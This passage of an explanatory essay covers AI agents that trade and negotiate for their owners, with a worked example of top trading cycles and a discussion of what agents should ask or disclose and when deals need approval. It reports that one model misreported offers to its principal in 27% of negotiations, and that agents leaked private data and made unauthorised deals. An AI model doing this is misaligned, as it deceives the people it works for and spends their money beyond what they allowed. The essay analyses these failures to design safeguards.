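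These agents' instructions stated their goals exactly, so they did not have the problem that limited the book traders. Yao and colleagues conclude that sharing more information would not be enough to close the gap. Swapping a book requires each side to agree, while sharing a pool requires two compatible purchases. A longer interview with Alice would help Rob choose a book for her, but it would not stop him from forgetting what he had promised another agent.

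### Letting a procedure do the matching

If agents make their mistakes in conversation, people could have them submit rankings to a central procedure instead. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared free negotiation between language-model agents with several such procedures, in settings like hiring and school admissions. The procedures generally produced matches that were more efficient and more *stable*. Matches are more stable when fewer pairs of parties would both rather have been matched with each other.

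One procedure they tested, top trading cycles, suits the book market well. Each person points to whoever owns the book she likes best. Whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, everyone in the loop takes the book she pointed to and leaves, and the rest point again. Suppose Alice, Ben and Chloe have these preferences:

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Ben's book | Her own | Chloe's book |
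| Ben | Chloe's book | His own | Alice's book |
| Chloe | Alice's book | Her own | Ben's book |

No two of them would both want to swap, so agents that bargain in pairs may find nothing to trade. The procedure finds the three-way trade, which gives everyone their first choice.

It also means that one agent's mistake about its owner can hurt other people. If Rob wrongly thinks that Alice likes her own book best, she points to herself and keeps it. Chloe can no longer get Alice's book, so she keeps her own, then Ben keeps his, and none of the three gets the book they wanted.

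Top trading cycles is *strategy-proof*, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for the side that proposes. In this procedure, applicants propose to their favourite schools, each school provisionally keeps the best applicants it has seen, and those it rejects propose to their next choice. A modified version of deferred acceptance is more efficient but not strategy-proof.

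Hoshino and colleagues found that language-model agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance and its modified version. But agents were not reliably more truthful when a procedure was strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences. Top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, did not always produce more honest reports than the modified version of deferred acceptance, where misreporting sometimes pays off. Designers who want honest agents will therefore have to test even strategy-proof procedures with them.

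An honest agent still reports only what it believes its owner wants. If it correctly predicts which option its owner prefers in 61% of pairs, it will truthfully submit a ranking with many errors, and the procedure will act on them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to resolve conflicts between the preferences of different agents' users. Auctions have the same limitation, because an agent that bids its honest estimate can win something its owner does not want.

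### What to ask before trading starts

People delegate partly to avoid making decisions themselves. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, describes delegation as a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes. An agent interviewing its user should therefore ask only for what it is most likely to need.

If the goods are known in advance, the agent should ask the person about them. Ranking ten books takes about 25 comparisons, or around four minutes at ten seconds each. That is no longer than the chat in Project Swap and would give the agent the person's whole ranking. This doesn't work when the goods are unknown or there are too many of them. Project Deal had more than 500 items, so its agents had to rely on people's general tastes, though they could at least have asked what people already owned.

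A spending limit caps what an agent can lose on a purchase, but it gives the agent little guidance on what to buy and no reason to keep looking for something better. The marketing company Dentsu gave two shopping agents, OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse, a credit card and a price cap for each category, such as $80 for toys. According to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*, Muse considered a single brand in eight of the ten tasks that did not specify one, and Dot considered fewer than two on average.

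### What to tell the other side

Agents need to reveal something in order to find good trades. In Yao and colleagues' game, agents could not coordinate well without talking. Similarly, a book trader that hides its owner's love of crime novels is less likely to be offered one. But revealing the worst terms its owner would accept helps the counterpart take more of the gain. Alice should therefore let Rob say that she wants a bicycle, but not the most she would pay for one.

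Agents sometimes reveal information that could weaken their user's bargaining position. In Project Deal, one man's agent advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for only $75 and settled for $65, so the disclosure seems to have done little harm, but the counterpart in Liu's benchmark would have taken the full $100 if that was the buyer's limit. It can also help to hide how eager the user is. In the same benchmark, an agent that reveals a deadline or a lack of alternatives gets at most half of the possible gain.

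Some information, such as a passport number, needs a separate rule because it has nothing to do with the price. The agent should not share it without the user's permission, whatever reason the counterpart gives. In Liu's tests, instructions alone often failed to prevent such sharing, so it would be safer not to give the agent access to the information until the user approves a specific use.

### Which deals need approval

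An agent that asks a question only when the expected gain outweighs the burden on the user will have two thresholds like those in Liu's benchmark. Suppose Alice wants to sell her bicycle for "about €200", and Rob thinks her true minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from €180 to €220. If answering a question takes €1 worth of Alice's time, Rob should refuse offers below about €189, accept offers above about €211, and ask her about those in between.

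A better interview can replace many of these questions. If Rob knew her minimum to within €5, he would need to ask only about offers within about 50 cents of €200. Asking fewer questions matters more as people use more agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

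The thresholds would not have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, because the agent had no reason to suspect a mistake. Some purchases should therefore require approval however confident the agent is, such as those above a fixed price or those that can't be returned. Software outside the agent can enforce such a rule, as it did for most unauthorised deals in Liu's test.

The request for approval also has to be accurate. In 27% of negotiations in Liu's tests, one model asked its principal to approve an amount that the counterpart had not offered. No other model did so in more than 7%. Some of these may have been requests to make a counter-offer, but a principal could still approve one thinking that she was accepting a real offer. The approval screen should therefore show the counterpart's actual terms, not the agent's summary.

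In a market like Project Deal, people could have approved every deal themselves. A list of five or six deals takes less than a minute to read, and the man with two snowboards would have spotted the duplicate at a glance. But each deal would have been provisional until both owners had seen it, and some owners would have used the delay to look for a better offer.
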